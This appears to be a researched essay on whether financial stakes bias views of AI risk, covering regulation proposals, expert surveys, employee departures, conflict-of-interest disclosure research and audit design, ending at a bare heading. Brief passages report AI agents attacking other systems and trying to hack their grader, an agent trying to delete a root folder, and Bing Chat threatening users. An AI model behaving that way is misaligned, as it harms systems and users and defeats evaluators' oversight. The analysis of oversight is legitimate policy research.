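The economist Alex Tabarrok, who shares a blog with Tyler Cowen, doubts that the standard model of regulatory capture applies to the AI companies. Cowen agrees, but thinks Tabarrok neglects a better explanation, which is that the leaders mainly want to win in the market and gain the power to achieve their ends before anybody else does. He considers capturing a regulator a minor part of this. He writes that the leaders worry about safety, but worry even more about someone else winning. He would prefer the companies to finish roughly level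 in a market that stays competitive.

Cowen's account helps explain how a sincere warning and a self-serving draft could come from the same company. A founder who believes his company is the world's best hope will see a regulator who can stop it as a danger to the world. He doesn't have to choose between his principles and his interests, because to him a rule that holds back his company looks like bad safety policy. The lawyers who write the details may never have debated superintelligence, and they have a client to protect.

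### The people who say there is little to fear

People who call the risk overblown also have a stake in AI. Well-known skeptics include Jensen Huang of Nvidia, the computer scientists Yann LeCun and Andrew Ng, and the investor Marc Andreessen.

LeCun won the Turing Award with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio for work on deep learning, the method behind today's AI. Hinton and Bengio now campaign about the dangers of AI, while LeCun runs an AI company that Alexander values at $3 billion. He has argued for years that language models don't understand the physical world and can't plan well in it. He also thinks that the desire to dominate comes from evolution, not intelligence, so engineers could build very intelligent machines that obey. His company is developing a different kind of AI, and it gains if investors conclude that language models are a dead end. He held these opinions before he founded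 the company, but he worked for Meta then, and Meta also had a large stake in AI.

Andrew Ng said in 2015 that worrying about killer robots was like worrying about overpopulation on Mars. In 2023 he told the *Australian Financial Review* that some large companies were spreading fear of extinction because they would rather not compete with open-source AI, which anyone can download and modify. Ng sells AI courses and runs a fund that builds AI startups, so strict rules could hurt his businesses. His interests are mixed, however, because in 2024 he joined the board of Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic.

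Andreessen's firm, Andreessen Horowitz, has invested in many AI companies, including OpenAI and xAI. In his 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*, he argued that AI is mathematics and code, has not evolved to struggle for survival, and therefore has no wish to kill anyone. He also divided the people who call for regulation into "Baptists", who sincerely believe in the danger, and "bootleggers", who profit from the rules, as bootleggers did during Prohibition. He counted some AI executives among the bootleggers.

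LeCun and Andreessen are probably right that intelligence alone does not produce a lust for power, but their argument is less reassuring than it seems. An AI system could do great damage while pursuing an ordinary goal, even if it never evolved to want anything. According to Amodei, the agents in the Hugging Face incident attacked other systems and tried to hack their grader to help their group succeed. Whether engineers can reliably prevent such behavior is an open question, and an investor's shares in AI companies are not evidence either way.

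The skeptics have a better case on competition, because a fixed cost does weigh more heavily on a startup, whatever Ng and Andreessen stand to gain from saying so. In a recording included in Chicago Booth's *Can AI Even Be Regulated?*, Andreessen says that Biden administration officials told him the government would completely control AI and advised him, "Don't fund AI startups." This is his own account of a private conversation. If it is accurate, it is evidence that some officials expected a market with only a few large companies, and it also describes a direct threat to his business.

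Accusing others of regulatory capture can itself be a lobbying tactic. The LessWrong forum post *reverse regulatory capture* uses its title for companies that complain of capture in order to avoid regulation. Sacks and Andreessen could be right about Anthropic's motives and still be making an argument that suits technology investors.

Opponents of AI regulation also spent heavily on the 2026 elections. The campaign group Leading the Future started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments, mostly from Andreessen Horowitz and from Greg Brockman and his wife. It said it wanted one national set of rules, and its first target was Alex Bores, a New York politician who had sponsored the state's AI safety law. On the other side, Anthropic announced a $20 million gift in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favor AI safeguards. *What the blue tsunami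 means for AI policy*, Transformer's analysis after the November vote, judged that the industry's groups had done poorly and the pro-safety groups well.

The donations are evidence against the simple view that AI companies warn of danger so that the government will regulate their rivals. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped pay for a campaign against state safety laws, while the company's chief executive welcomed a call to slow down. Brockman gave his own money, so his gift doesn't represent OpenAI's policy, but it went to a cause that would spare the company a good deal of regulation. Anthropic gave to candidates who might restrict it but might also pass laws it had helped to write, which makes its gift hard to interpret.

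### Four details that separate the proposals

Whether someone supports or opposes regulation in general is weak evidence of their motives, because either position can serve their interests. Their position on a few details of a proposed law is better evidence. Between October and November, Anthropic's stated position on most of these details moved away from what would suit a leading AI company.

| Detail | What would suit a leading company | October draft | November essay |
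|---|---|---|---|
| Who may evaluate models | Evaluators it chooses and pays, with no outside standards | Evaluators certify themselves, and companies may pay them | Evaluators work inside companies with employee-like access |
| Who can stop a model | Nobody, or a court after a long argument | The government, if it persuades a court | The government could block risky training |
| State laws | A mild federal law that replaces them | Federal law overrides state laws on frontier AI | States could go further in most areas |
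| Liability | Protection for companies that follow the rules | State common law on liability stays in place | Following the rules gives no protection |

The November essay came after weeks of criticism, so the change may show that Anthropic responds to pressure, that it had always meant to ask for more, or both. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, strongly agrees with Amodei on state laws and liability, but says that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing when it hurts the company and sometimes doesn't. The next version of the bill that Anthropic's lobbyists give Congress will be better evidence than either essay.

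State laws are the clearest of the four. A federal law that sets a minimum and lets states add to it can only increase what a company must do. One that also sets a maximum may reduce it, particularly if no federal agency can tighten the rules later, as in the October draft. People can honestly want a single national standard, since 50 different ones would be expensive to follow and small companies would struggle most. But anyone who wants uniform rules because they are simpler should be willing to make them strict. Cimino accepted this in principle, saying that Congress should override state laws on AI safety only if it passes a very strong federal standard.

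Evaluators raise questions about who chooses them, who pays them and what happens when they find something wrong. Amodei compared his embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf objected that bank supervisors matter only because the government can punish a bank that ignores them. Safety organizations also have an interest, because a law that requires evaluators will create work for groups such as METR, which Amodei named as an example. These groups may sincerely come to believe that the law should require a great deal of evaluation.

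Licensing rules can help or restrict established AI companies, depending on who needs the license. Requiring a license to build AI burdens newcomers most, so an established company that asks for this rule deserves suspicion unless the rule exempts small developers or applies only to the most powerful models. Requiring a license to evaluate AI mostly restricts the companies being evaluated, because it stops them from choosing a lenient evaluator. Anthropic's draft asked for neither, which weakens the charge that the company wanted to shut out competitors but supports the charge that it wanted lenient oversight.

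Liability is a useful test of both warnings and reassurances about AI risk. Under ordinary liability law, a company pays for the harm it causes when it fails to take reasonable care. Amodei wants to keep this and add regulation, which would leave Anthropic paying for both. An investor who thinks the risk of catastrophe is close to zero should not mind if his companies are fully liable for one, since he doesn't expect them ever to have to pay. He could reasonably object to lawsuits over accidents they didn't cause. But if he wants protection from liability for catastrophes, he is asking the public to bear a risk that he says is close to zero.

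## Do beliefs follow the stake? Expert surveys and employees who quit

Alexander argues that AI experts with no ties to the companies are just as worried about AI as the companies' employees. If he is right, that counts against the view that money drives beliefs about AI risk. On that view, people who would lose money in a slowdown would play the danger down, and people who use the danger as advertising would play it up. Either way, industry researchers would differ from academics. Surveys are the obvious way to check, though most existing ones were designed to measure something else.

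### Two surveys that seem to disagree

Alexander relies on a 2024 survey by AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed AI researchers in four separate years since 2016. The 1,580 respondents had presented papers at large AI conferences, and most were academics. More than half gave at least a 10% chance that AI would wipe out humanity or permanently disempower it, and 72% wanted the field to give safety research more priority. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports that in the 2023 survey, between 38% and 51% gave such an outcome at least a 10% chance, depending on the wording of the question.

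In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) at University College London (UCL) report what looks like the opposite result. They surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers in the summer of 2024, and 3,718 answered the question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" in their own words. Only 3.4% named existential risk, the danger of an irreversible catastrophe such as extinction. More people named malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the effect on jobs (7.1%). In the same survey, 87% thought that AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks.

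Both results can be true because the surveys asked different questions. AI Impacts described an outcome and asked how likely it was. The UCL team let people name any worry, so someone who thought extinction was possible could still name something else. Similarly, a homeowner may think there is a 10% chance that a flood will destroy her house and still say she worries most about the leaking roof. Some of the difference also comes from how the UCL team sorted the answers. It counted separately the 4.0% of people who wrote about aligning or controlling AI and the 1.0% who wrote about human disempowerment, which AI Impacts groups with extinction.

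One drawback of asking for a probability is that people will give one even if they have hardly thought about the subject. AI Impacts' *FAQ* reports that in 2023, respondents who had given little or very little thought to smarter-than-human machines gave a median of 5%, the same as everyone else. This is good evidence that activists did not inflate the result, but it also suggests that 5% is partly a default for people who are unsure. In another team's experiment, people gave extinction probabilities almost a million times lower when they saw examples of rare events, such as death by lightning, and answered in the form "1 in X". Researchers' forecasts of progress are unstable too. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that their median date moved by more than 69 years when the question changed from machines that can do most jobs to the full automation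 of labor.

The survey results show that many AI researchers don't dismiss the possibility of extinction, but that few consider it their main concern. The results are a poor guide to the size of the risk.

### Who answers, and who asks

In 2023 AI Impacts wrote to about 20,000 researchers who had published at six leading venues. It offered to pay them, described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and heard back from 15%. The UCL team wrote to 99,516 people and did not pay them. It reports a response rate of 7.6%, which counts everyone who started the survey. AI Impacts puts the UCL rate at 4%, which matches the share of people whose answers the team analyzed (4,260).

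Low response rates can bias a survey if worried people are more likely to answer, and a survey at Harvard shows how large this kind of bias can be. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that people attending an event on the subject gave a median estimate of around 50%, compared with 5% among AI researchers who had earlier answered nearly the same question. The slight difference in wording and advances in AI between the surveys may explain some of the gap, but much of it probably reflects who chooses to attend such an event.

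The survey teams have stakes too. AI Impacts has ties to the AI safety community, which would have less to do if researchers thought the risk negligible. The UCL team works on responsible innovation and public dialogue, and it concludes that policymakers should concentrate on present concerns and hold more public dialogue. Each team criticizes the other's methods. Katja Grace, who leads the AI Impacts survey, considers it unlikely that she would skew results to please funders, and points out that it would be odd to spend $100,000 paying respondents to reduce bias and then introduce bias herself. That is a fair answer to an accusation of deliberately skewing results, but motivated reasoning could have entered earlier, when each team decided which question was worth asking.

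### Researchers in industry and at universities

AI Impacts checked in 2023 whether industry and academic researchers differed, and reports that both groups gave a median of at least 5%. So researchers in industry don't generally dismiss the danger. But the two medians could still differ a good deal, since 5% is only a minimum.

In the UCL survey, 77% of respondents worked at universities or research organizations. Karanam, who sorted most of the answers, writes in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the share naming existential risk was about the same in industry and academia. Researchers in firms were more likely to think the public worries too much about AI, and almost none of them named environmental damage, compared with 2% of university researchers. Self-interest could explain both differences, but it doesn't explain why people in firms were also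 more likely to worry about hype (7% compared with 4%) and jobs (9% compared with 7%).

In the UCL survey, 47% of academics and 43% of industry researchers said that AI companies should need explicit permission from whoever created the text or images they use as training data. The two groups hardly differed, even though such a rule could cost the companies a lot of money.

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) contains a fuller comparison. Field emailed 1,090 people and got 111 responses. Participants rated their agreement with nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). These are the average ratings for six of the statements.

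| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| We can always turn off AIs if they behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |
| Technical AI researchers should consider catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |
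| Some AIs may have moral status | 4.29 | 3.29 | 3.21 |

People in industry were slightly more likely than academics to call catastrophic risks overstated. The gap is about a quarter of a standard deviation, roughly what we would expect from the experiments on eating meat. But the published averages appear to include only 14 people from industry, so the gap could easily be due to chance. The other answers don't form a pattern either. Industry respondents were less confident than academics that people can always switch AI off, and they more firmly rejected the idea that safety work wastes time.

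Safety researchers differed from both groups far more than those groups differed from each other. They have a stake in the danger being real, because they work on it. But there seem to have been only seven or eight of them, and most came from one AI safety fellowship in Cambridge, whose members had presumably applied because they were already worried. The safety researchers also knew the arguments better. Among academics, 70% had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all tend to seek things like self-preservation. Across the whole survey, the people least familiar with such ideas were the least concerned. This could be because learning the arguments makes people worry, or because worried people seek them out.

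The largest recent panel can't settle the question because only nine of its 272 experts worked for companies at the frontier of AI development. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) describes how the experts rated 24 risks in late 2025, read one another's anonymous reasons and revised their answers over three rounds. They estimated that, if organizations carry on as they are, the chance of catastrophic harm within five years is 21.5% from dangerous AI capabilities and 16.6% from companies or countries racing each other. "Catastrophic" could mean a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, which is far short of extinction.

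Saeri and colleagues write that collecting answers anonymously and reporting only totals limits the influence of individual interests. This works if those interests bias answers in different directions, but a bias that most of the panel shared would remain in the totals. The experts gave AI developers and governments most of the responsibility for addressing the risks, and hardly any of the experts were frontier developers.

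### Insiders expect faster progress

Company staff expect more of AI than outsiders do. In Anthropic's *The AI expectations gap* (October 2026), 91% of the company's staff who responded expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of US adults, although the two groups largely agreed about what AI could already do. Outside experts have also been more cautious than company leaders. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that the vast majority of its panel's forecasts fell far short of the leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence.

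Anyone who owns Anthropic shares has a financial motive to believe that AI will soon make Nobel-level discoveries, but two other explanations fit the gap just as well. People who already believed this may have been more likely to join the company, or employees may know things that outsiders don't. The survey also compares AI company employees with people who mostly know little about AI. Comparing the employees with academic AI researchers would at least remove that difference in expertise.

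Forecasts like these can eventually show how much insiders know. The median expert on Murphy and colleagues' panel, for example, gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium Prize Problem in mathematics by 2040. If company staff answered the same questions more accurately than the panel, that would be evidence against the idea that owning shares had made them too optimistic.

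### The risks that developers get around to

A survey of beliefs can miss the effect of a stake that mainly changes what people do. For *The Perils of Agency*, Lee, He and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 IBM developers who build AI agents for customers. Each developer ranked five risks they had already rated as relevant to their own product, and explained the order.

Developers gave risks higher priority when they threatened the agent's performance, its adoption by users or the needs of a client. They paid less attention to job losses and users' privacy. They also hesitated over safeguards that would delay the product, make it less useful or fall outside what they saw as their responsibility. The loss of usefulness is hard to avoid with agents, because customers want them to act on their own and most safeguards restrict that.

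None of this required anyone to deny a risk. When a cybersecurity team caught one developer's agent trying to find and delete the root folder, which holds everything on a computer, the agent's behavior endangered both the system and the product. A job lost at another company isn't a fault in the product, so no one champions that problem in the same way.

The study has no comparison group, and all the developers worked for one company. IBM employed three of the researchers who sorted the interviews, though they checked their work with colleagues elsewhere. The developers' priorities may simply reflect their job, which is to make the agent work while other people look after privacy. Whether the cause is money or the division of labor, a company organized like this will fix the failures its customers notice sooner than the harms to everyone else.

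### What the people who left gave up

Some former employees have risked or given up money for their opinions. Alexander reports that when Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticize the company, even though refusing could have cost him $2 million in equity. Kokotajlo puts the chance that AI kills everyone at about 80%. Jacob Coxon spent three years working on the early stages of training models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, two months before it sold shares to the public, and Alexander thinks he probably gave up millions of dollars.

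These reports describe what Kokotajlo put at risk and what Coxon probably lost, but neither loss is confirmed. Employees who leave forfeit the shares they have not yet earned but may keep the rest. If they do, they still have a stake in the company they are criticizing.

Other researchers also quit, though less has been said about the money involved. Paul Christiano left OpenAI in 2021 to found a nonprofit that works on AI alignment, and later put the chance of doom at 50% soon after AI reaches human level. In September 2026 he said he saw "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term" (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*). Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to warn about AI full time, and has put the chance that it destroys humanity at between 10% and 50%. Alexander counts Hinton among the experts with no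 ties to a major AI company, but Hinton worked for one until he resigned.

Giving up a large sum is good evidence that a person means what they say, and it makes the advertising explanation very unlikely for these people. It is weaker evidence of how much they sacrificed, because someone who expects to die before he can spend most of his money values it at less than its face value. If he puts the chance of that at 80%, $2 million is worth about $400,000 to him.

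In posts quoted in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), Coxon also wrote that AI's builders sincerely think it could wipe everyone out before the decade is over, and added, "This is not a marketing stunt." He said that many executives and senior researchers use milder words with the press than in private. If he is right, they publicly understate the danger they believe in, while cynics accuse them of exaggerating it. But Coxon is only one witness, and his decision to quit looks more reasonable if his former colleagues share his fears.

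### Staying at the company and saying it anyway

Soon after Coxon resigned, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, said there was more than a 10% chance that AI "could kill all humans" (CBS News, *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*, 2026). He considered the current risks low, and his estimate applied to a future without proper safeguards (Maxwell, *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*, 2026). Neel Nanda, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, put the chance of extinction at 10% or more and called that "ridiculously high" (The Jerusalem Post, *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*).

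Working for an AI company doesn't prevent people from holding alarming beliefs or stating them in public, but it may affect how high they estimate the risk to be. A safety researcher can stay most comfortably if she thinks the danger is large enough to need her work and small enough for that work to succeed. An estimate of 10% fits this well, but many academics give similar estimates, so self-interest isn't needed to explain it.

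In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement warning that automated AI research could push AI's capabilities beyond anyone's ability to understand or control them. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The signatories included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, Dario Amodei, and several of Anthropic's other founders, and numbered more than 1,200 by the next day, according to Fortune (2026).

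The statement shows that concern isn't confined to a few dissidents or to one company, but it is much weaker evidence that employees will act against their interests. Many signatories took little risk because their bosses had also signed. They asked only for the option of slowing down, and if governments ever used that option on every company at once, no employer would fall behind its rivals. Some researchers would go further. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of respondents favored slowing or stopping frontier AI development.

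The number of signatories should also be compared with the number of people who could have signed. Anthropic alone had about 5,300 employees by November, so even if all 1,171 original signatories had worked there, they would have made up only 22% of its staff. Those who didn't sign may have disagreed, feared for their careers or never opened the email.

### Following the same people as their stakes change

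Alexander concludes that people at AI companies are no more likely to raise the alarm than people who have left or never worked there. He may be right, but he gives examples rather than rates. Even accurate rates wouldn't isolate the effect of a stake, because people choose their jobs partly based on what they believe about AI, and the most worried are the most likely to leave.

Departures alone can make a company look complacent. Suppose that 20 of a company's 100 employees put the risk of catastrophe at 50% and the other 80 put it at 5%, so the average is 14%. If half of the worried group resigns, the average among those who remain drops to 10%, although nobody has changed their mind. The ten who left aren't a neutral comparison group. They may now depend on donors, readers or a new employer who shares their concerns, and they would find it painful to learn they had given up a lot of money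 for nothing.

A better study would survey the same people repeatedly. Researchers could recruit applicants for jobs at AI companies, ask for their views before they learned whether they had been hired, and survey them again every year, wherever they ended up working. The effect of joining would be the change among those who joined minus the change among those who went elsewhere. If the joiners' average estimate of the chance of catastrophe fell from 12% to 8% while the others' fell from 12% to 11%, joining would appear to have lowered it by 3 percentage points.

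But people who join a company gain new colleagues and inside information as well as shares. To separate these effects, the study could include outside evaluators with the kind of access Amodei has promised them. They would learn much of what the staff learn but own no equity. If the evaluators' views changed as much as the staff's, information would be the more likely cause.

The way AI companies pay their staff offers several sharper tests:

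- **Joining before or after a jump in the share price.** Two engineers who start the same job a few months apart may receive stock worth the same amount on the day, but if the valuation doubles in between, the earlier one ends up with twice as many shares. They know much the same about AI and probably held similar views when they applied. If the size of a stake matters, the engineer with more shares should be less worried.
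- **Vesting, when shares become the employee's to keep.** The company sets the dates years ahead, so a change of opinion can't cause them. Employees already expect the shares, so vesting makes them little richer, but they no longer lose those shares by resigning. A rise in stated risk just afterwards would suggest that fear of losing the money had been holding it down.
- **Selling.** People who lose faith in a company tend to sell, so a simple before-and-after comparison would confuse cause and effect. It would be better to use a date on which all staff first become free to sell, or a company buyback in which a lottery decides whose shares it takes.

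The questions would have to stay identical from year to year, since small changes in wording have large effects on the answers. They should cover forecasts that researchers can check within a year or two, the chance of catastrophe, and how much risk a company may impose on other people. The accident experiments suggest that a stake would most affect answers about imposed risk. Employers must never see individual answers, because employees would then answer to appear loyal.

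The study would need a manageable number of people because it would partly compare each person's answers with their own earlier ones. If people's answers in one year correlate at 0.7 with their answers in the next, detecting an effect of 0.25 standard deviations would take about 150 people in each group, and detecting an effect of 0.15 would take about 420. One large company could supply enough staff. The researchers would also have to keep surveying people who resigned. Otherwise, if worried employees left, average worry among those remaining would fall, and it would look as though owning shares had reassured them.

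## Disclosure and independent audit

A study that followed company staff would take years, and meanwhile governments have to rely on research that AI companies often pay for or help write. Two common remedies for a conflict of interest are disclosure, in which people reveal what they stand to gain, and independent audit, in which someone without a stake checks the work. Neither has much of a record in AI yet, but researchers have tested both in other fields.

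### Company money in AI research

Bosten and Kleinberg counted language-technology papers and found that the share with a company author stayed below a quarter from 2002 to 2018, then rose to a peak of 36% in 2022. Company authors are most common at the leading conferences. At EMNLP, one of the largest, 35% of papers had a company author, compared with 18% at workshops. Of the 16,226 papers with a company author, 1,574 had only company authors, and the rest also had university authors.

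These counts are a rough measure of conflicts of interest. Bosten and Kleinberg include any company affiliation, even if the company gains nothing from the paper's result. They leave out a professor who owns shares in an AI company or depends on its grants, unless she also lists it as an employer. The association that runs these conferences did not require authors to declare conflicts, and Bosten and Kleinberg suggest adding a box for this to the submission form.

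Undeclared interests also appear in writing meant for lawmakers. In 2024, 17 researchers published *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*, which argued that governments should demand strong evidence of a risk before committing to major regulation. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, point out that five of the 17 had ties to for-profit companies that the article did not mention. One was Meta's vice president of AI research, and the other four had co-founded companies, including Databricks and Together.ai. In October 2024 the article gained a note that several authors had "unlisted affiliations", but the note didn't list those affiliations.

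Casper and colleagues call these ties "conveniently hidden", which implies a motive that they don't demonstrate. The jobs were hardly secret, and the 12 authors for whom they report no such ties signed the same argument. Casper and colleagues also wrote to rebut that argument, because they think waiting for strong evidence delays the rules that would produce that evidence. But a lawmaker would have had to look the authors up to learn that regulation could affect their companies.

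### The same drugs with different funders

The best measurements of how company money affects research come from medicine. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), a review of 75 papers, found that studies funded by a product's manufacturer were 27% more likely than other studies to report that the product worked. If half of independent studies favored a drug, about 64% of company-funded ones would. Manufacturer-funded studies were also 34% more likely to reach favorable conclusions, although Cochrane rates the evidence for this as low quality.

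A careful reader of these studies would probably not have noticed a problem. The company-funded studies did as well as the others on most standard checks of method, and better on blinding (keeping patients and doctors from knowing who receives which treatment). But their conclusions matched their results less often.

*Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) found that, across all the psychiatric drugs it covered, a product looked 49% more effective when its maker sponsored the trial. Companies might pay for trials of better drugs, so to account for this the paper compared trials that tested the same drugs against each other but had different funders. For example, the drug company Wyeth was the sole funder of 14 trials of its antidepressant Effexor against a rival, Prozac. Effexor did better in 12 of them, but in only one of the three trials with other funding.

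Most of this difference arose because some trials were never published. Companies' trials were more likely to be published when the sponsor's drug did well, so the published record could mislead even if every published trial was honest. The difference shrank after 2005, when leading medical journals began to require researchers to register trials in advance. Oostrom notes that other research practices changed around the same time, so registration may not explain the whole decline.

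Clinical trial results still usually favor the company that pays. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* reports that 92% of trials funded only by industry favored the sponsor's product, compared with 80% of those with mixed funding. This comparison doesn't isolate bias, because both groups had industry money and the companies may have chosen to fund different kinds of trial in each group.

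Company sponsorship also seems to affect results more when researchers have more freedom in how they do a study. In *The Conflict-of-Interest Discount in the Marketplace of Ideas*, Barrios, Lancieri and colleagues (2025) pooled medical reviews published over 25 years. In observational studies, where researchers analyze what happened without assigning treatments, sponsorship multiplied the odds of a significant result by 22. We should be cautious about such a large figure, but the difference between sponsored and unsponsored studies was much smaller in randomized trials. Methods for AI safety testing are less settled than those for randomized trials, so a company has more choice about what to test and how to describe the result.

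An AI company could run forty safety tests, publish the ten most reassuring and describe each accurately. Outsiders would know what was missing if companies had to list their tests in a public register before running them. At present, companies can also decline to explain failures that the public has already seen. Casper and colleagues mention Microsoft's Bing Chat, which threatened some users in 2023. Microsoft fixed the product but never published a report on what had gone wrong.

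### What advisers do once they have disclosed

Disclosure leaves a conflict of interest in place and relies on the audience to adjust for it. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) tested whether audiences can do this and whether disclosure changes how advisers behave. Cain's dissertation of the same title gives the fullest account.

In the experiment, 147 students played a guessing game with six jars of coins. Half were guessers, who saw each jar from about three feet away for ten seconds and earned more for accurate guesses. The others were advisers, who examined the jars closely, knew that each held between $10 and $30, and wrote down a suggested value for a guesser. Some advisers earned more when the guess was accurate. Others earned more when it was too high, and in half of those cases the guesser saw this disclosed in large type under the advice.

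| Average per jar (true value $18.16) | Adviser paid for accuracy | Adviser paid for high guesses, not disclosed | Adviser paid for high guesses, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's private estimate | $15.62 | $16.79 | $16.95 |
| Adviser's advice | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Guesser's estimate | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of guesser's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Guesser's earnings | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

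Advisers inflated their advice by about twice as much when the guesser knew about the conflict. Guessers who read the warning moved further from the advice they received, by $7.64 instead of $5.17, but the advice had risen by $4. Their average guess happened to be almost exactly right, because people tended to underestimate the jars' value and the inflated advice raised their guesses. But individual guesses were less accurate than without disclosure, and the guessers earned less, though the drop in earnings narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

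Cain and colleagues offer two explanations. Advisers may exaggerate because they expect the audience to discount what they say, or they may feel free to exaggerate because the audience has been warned, a form of moral licensing. Other experiments on moral licensing have replicated poorly, so the first explanation is safer.

The jar experiment may have made disclosure look worse than it is, because guessers had little information. In a second experiment, 261 people estimated the prices of four houses near the university, with details of each house in front of them. The houses had sold for about $190,000 on average. Advisers who gained from high guesses suggested $236,000 when their conflict was secret and $255,000 when they had to disclose it. A later direct replication also found that advisers inflated their advice more after disclosing. It found little clear effect on the people they advised,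 but when both sets of results were combined, those people ended up with less money under disclosure.

Disclosure can also make advice harder to refuse. *The Burden of Disclosure*, by Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, reports six experiments showing that people could trust an adviser less after learning of the adviser's conflict of interest but feel more pressure to do what the adviser wanted. They might not want to seem suspicious, or might feel obliged to help the adviser gain. The pressure eases when people can decide in private, so a lawmaker reading an AI executive's essay may find it easier to reject the advice than a junior official meeting that executive in person.

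*Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* (Cain and Banker, 2020) describes three sets of experiments in which other researchers found that disclosure worked. In one, it reduced bias when advisers could build a reputation and their audience learned how good the advice had been. In another, it worked when the audience could punish bad advice, and in the third, when advisers followed a professional norm of putting clients first.

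Cain and Banker reply that these experiments made dishonesty unrealistically easy to spot. Many advisers knew a narrow range in which the true answer lay, so advice outside it was plainly a lie. Outside the laboratory, most advisers with a conflict of interest don't know the right answer and may believe what they are saying. Cain has a stake in this dispute because he co-wrote the experiments that the newer ones challenge, but anyone can check the difference in design. That difference matters a good deal for AI because nobody can soon check a chief executive's claim that catastrophe is unlikely, let alone show that he knew better.

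Expert readers do seem to take account of disclosures. *Do Conflict of Interests Disclosures Work?* reports that when medical journals changed their policies and authors had to reveal conflicts, other researchers cited those authors' earlier articles less. In the survey by Barrios and colleagues, economists and members of the public said that learning of a conflict reduced their trust in a finding by 28% on average. The amount of money hardly mattered, with a $10,000 consulting fee cutting trust by 37% and a $1 million fee by 44%. Respondents were rating imaginary papers in a survey they knew was about conflicts of interest, so they may have reacted more strongly than they would in ordinary reading.

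Disclosure probably helps least with the best-known AI builders, because people already know that the head of an AI company owns shares in it. It would help more with professors, evaluators and campaigners, whose funding is less obvious. Disclosure is easy and readers are entitled to it, but it doesn't improve the advice. *The paradox of disclosure* (Sah, 2023) argues for policies that resolve conflicts of interest instead of only revealing them, and a trial in India shows one way to do that.

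### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

In 1996 the state of Gujarat began requiring factories that could pollute heavily to hire a private auditor every year. The auditor visited three times, measured the pollution and reported to both the factory and the state regulator. Auditors needed a new certificate every two years, could not audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificates for false reports.

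Factories chose and paid their own auditors, and an auditor who reported bad news could lose the client. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, heard that a report could cost as little as $200 to $300, less than the cost of taking the measurements, so some auditors were presumably not taking them.

Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment involving 473 factories. Of these, 233 were chosen at random to enter a new audit system, according to 3ie, which funds evaluations of public policy and helped pay for this one. Each factory in the new system had to accept a randomly assigned auditor. A central pool paid the auditors a fixed fee, high enough to cover the measurements and leave a modest profit. Engineers from independent agencies made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of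 the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings agreed with the engineers' readings.

Under the old system, auditors reported in 29% of audits that a factory met a pollution limit when the back-check showed that it didn't. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they were unlikely to attract attention. Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to report a false pass. Better auditors don't explain the difference, because some worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully at the factories that had not hired them.

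The factories responded by cutting their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. That is a small effect by the usual convention, but most of the reduction came from the dirtiest factories. Gujarat's regulator can close a factory or cut off its water and electricity, and in practice it saves the harshest penalties for the worst offenders, so those factories had the most to fear from an honest report.

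Because the changes were introduced together, the trial can't show which mattered most. Duflo and colleagues have some non-randomized evidence that the accuracy bonus helped by itself. They also warn that the results might not apply to other industries or countries.

### Who chooses, pays and checks AI evaluators

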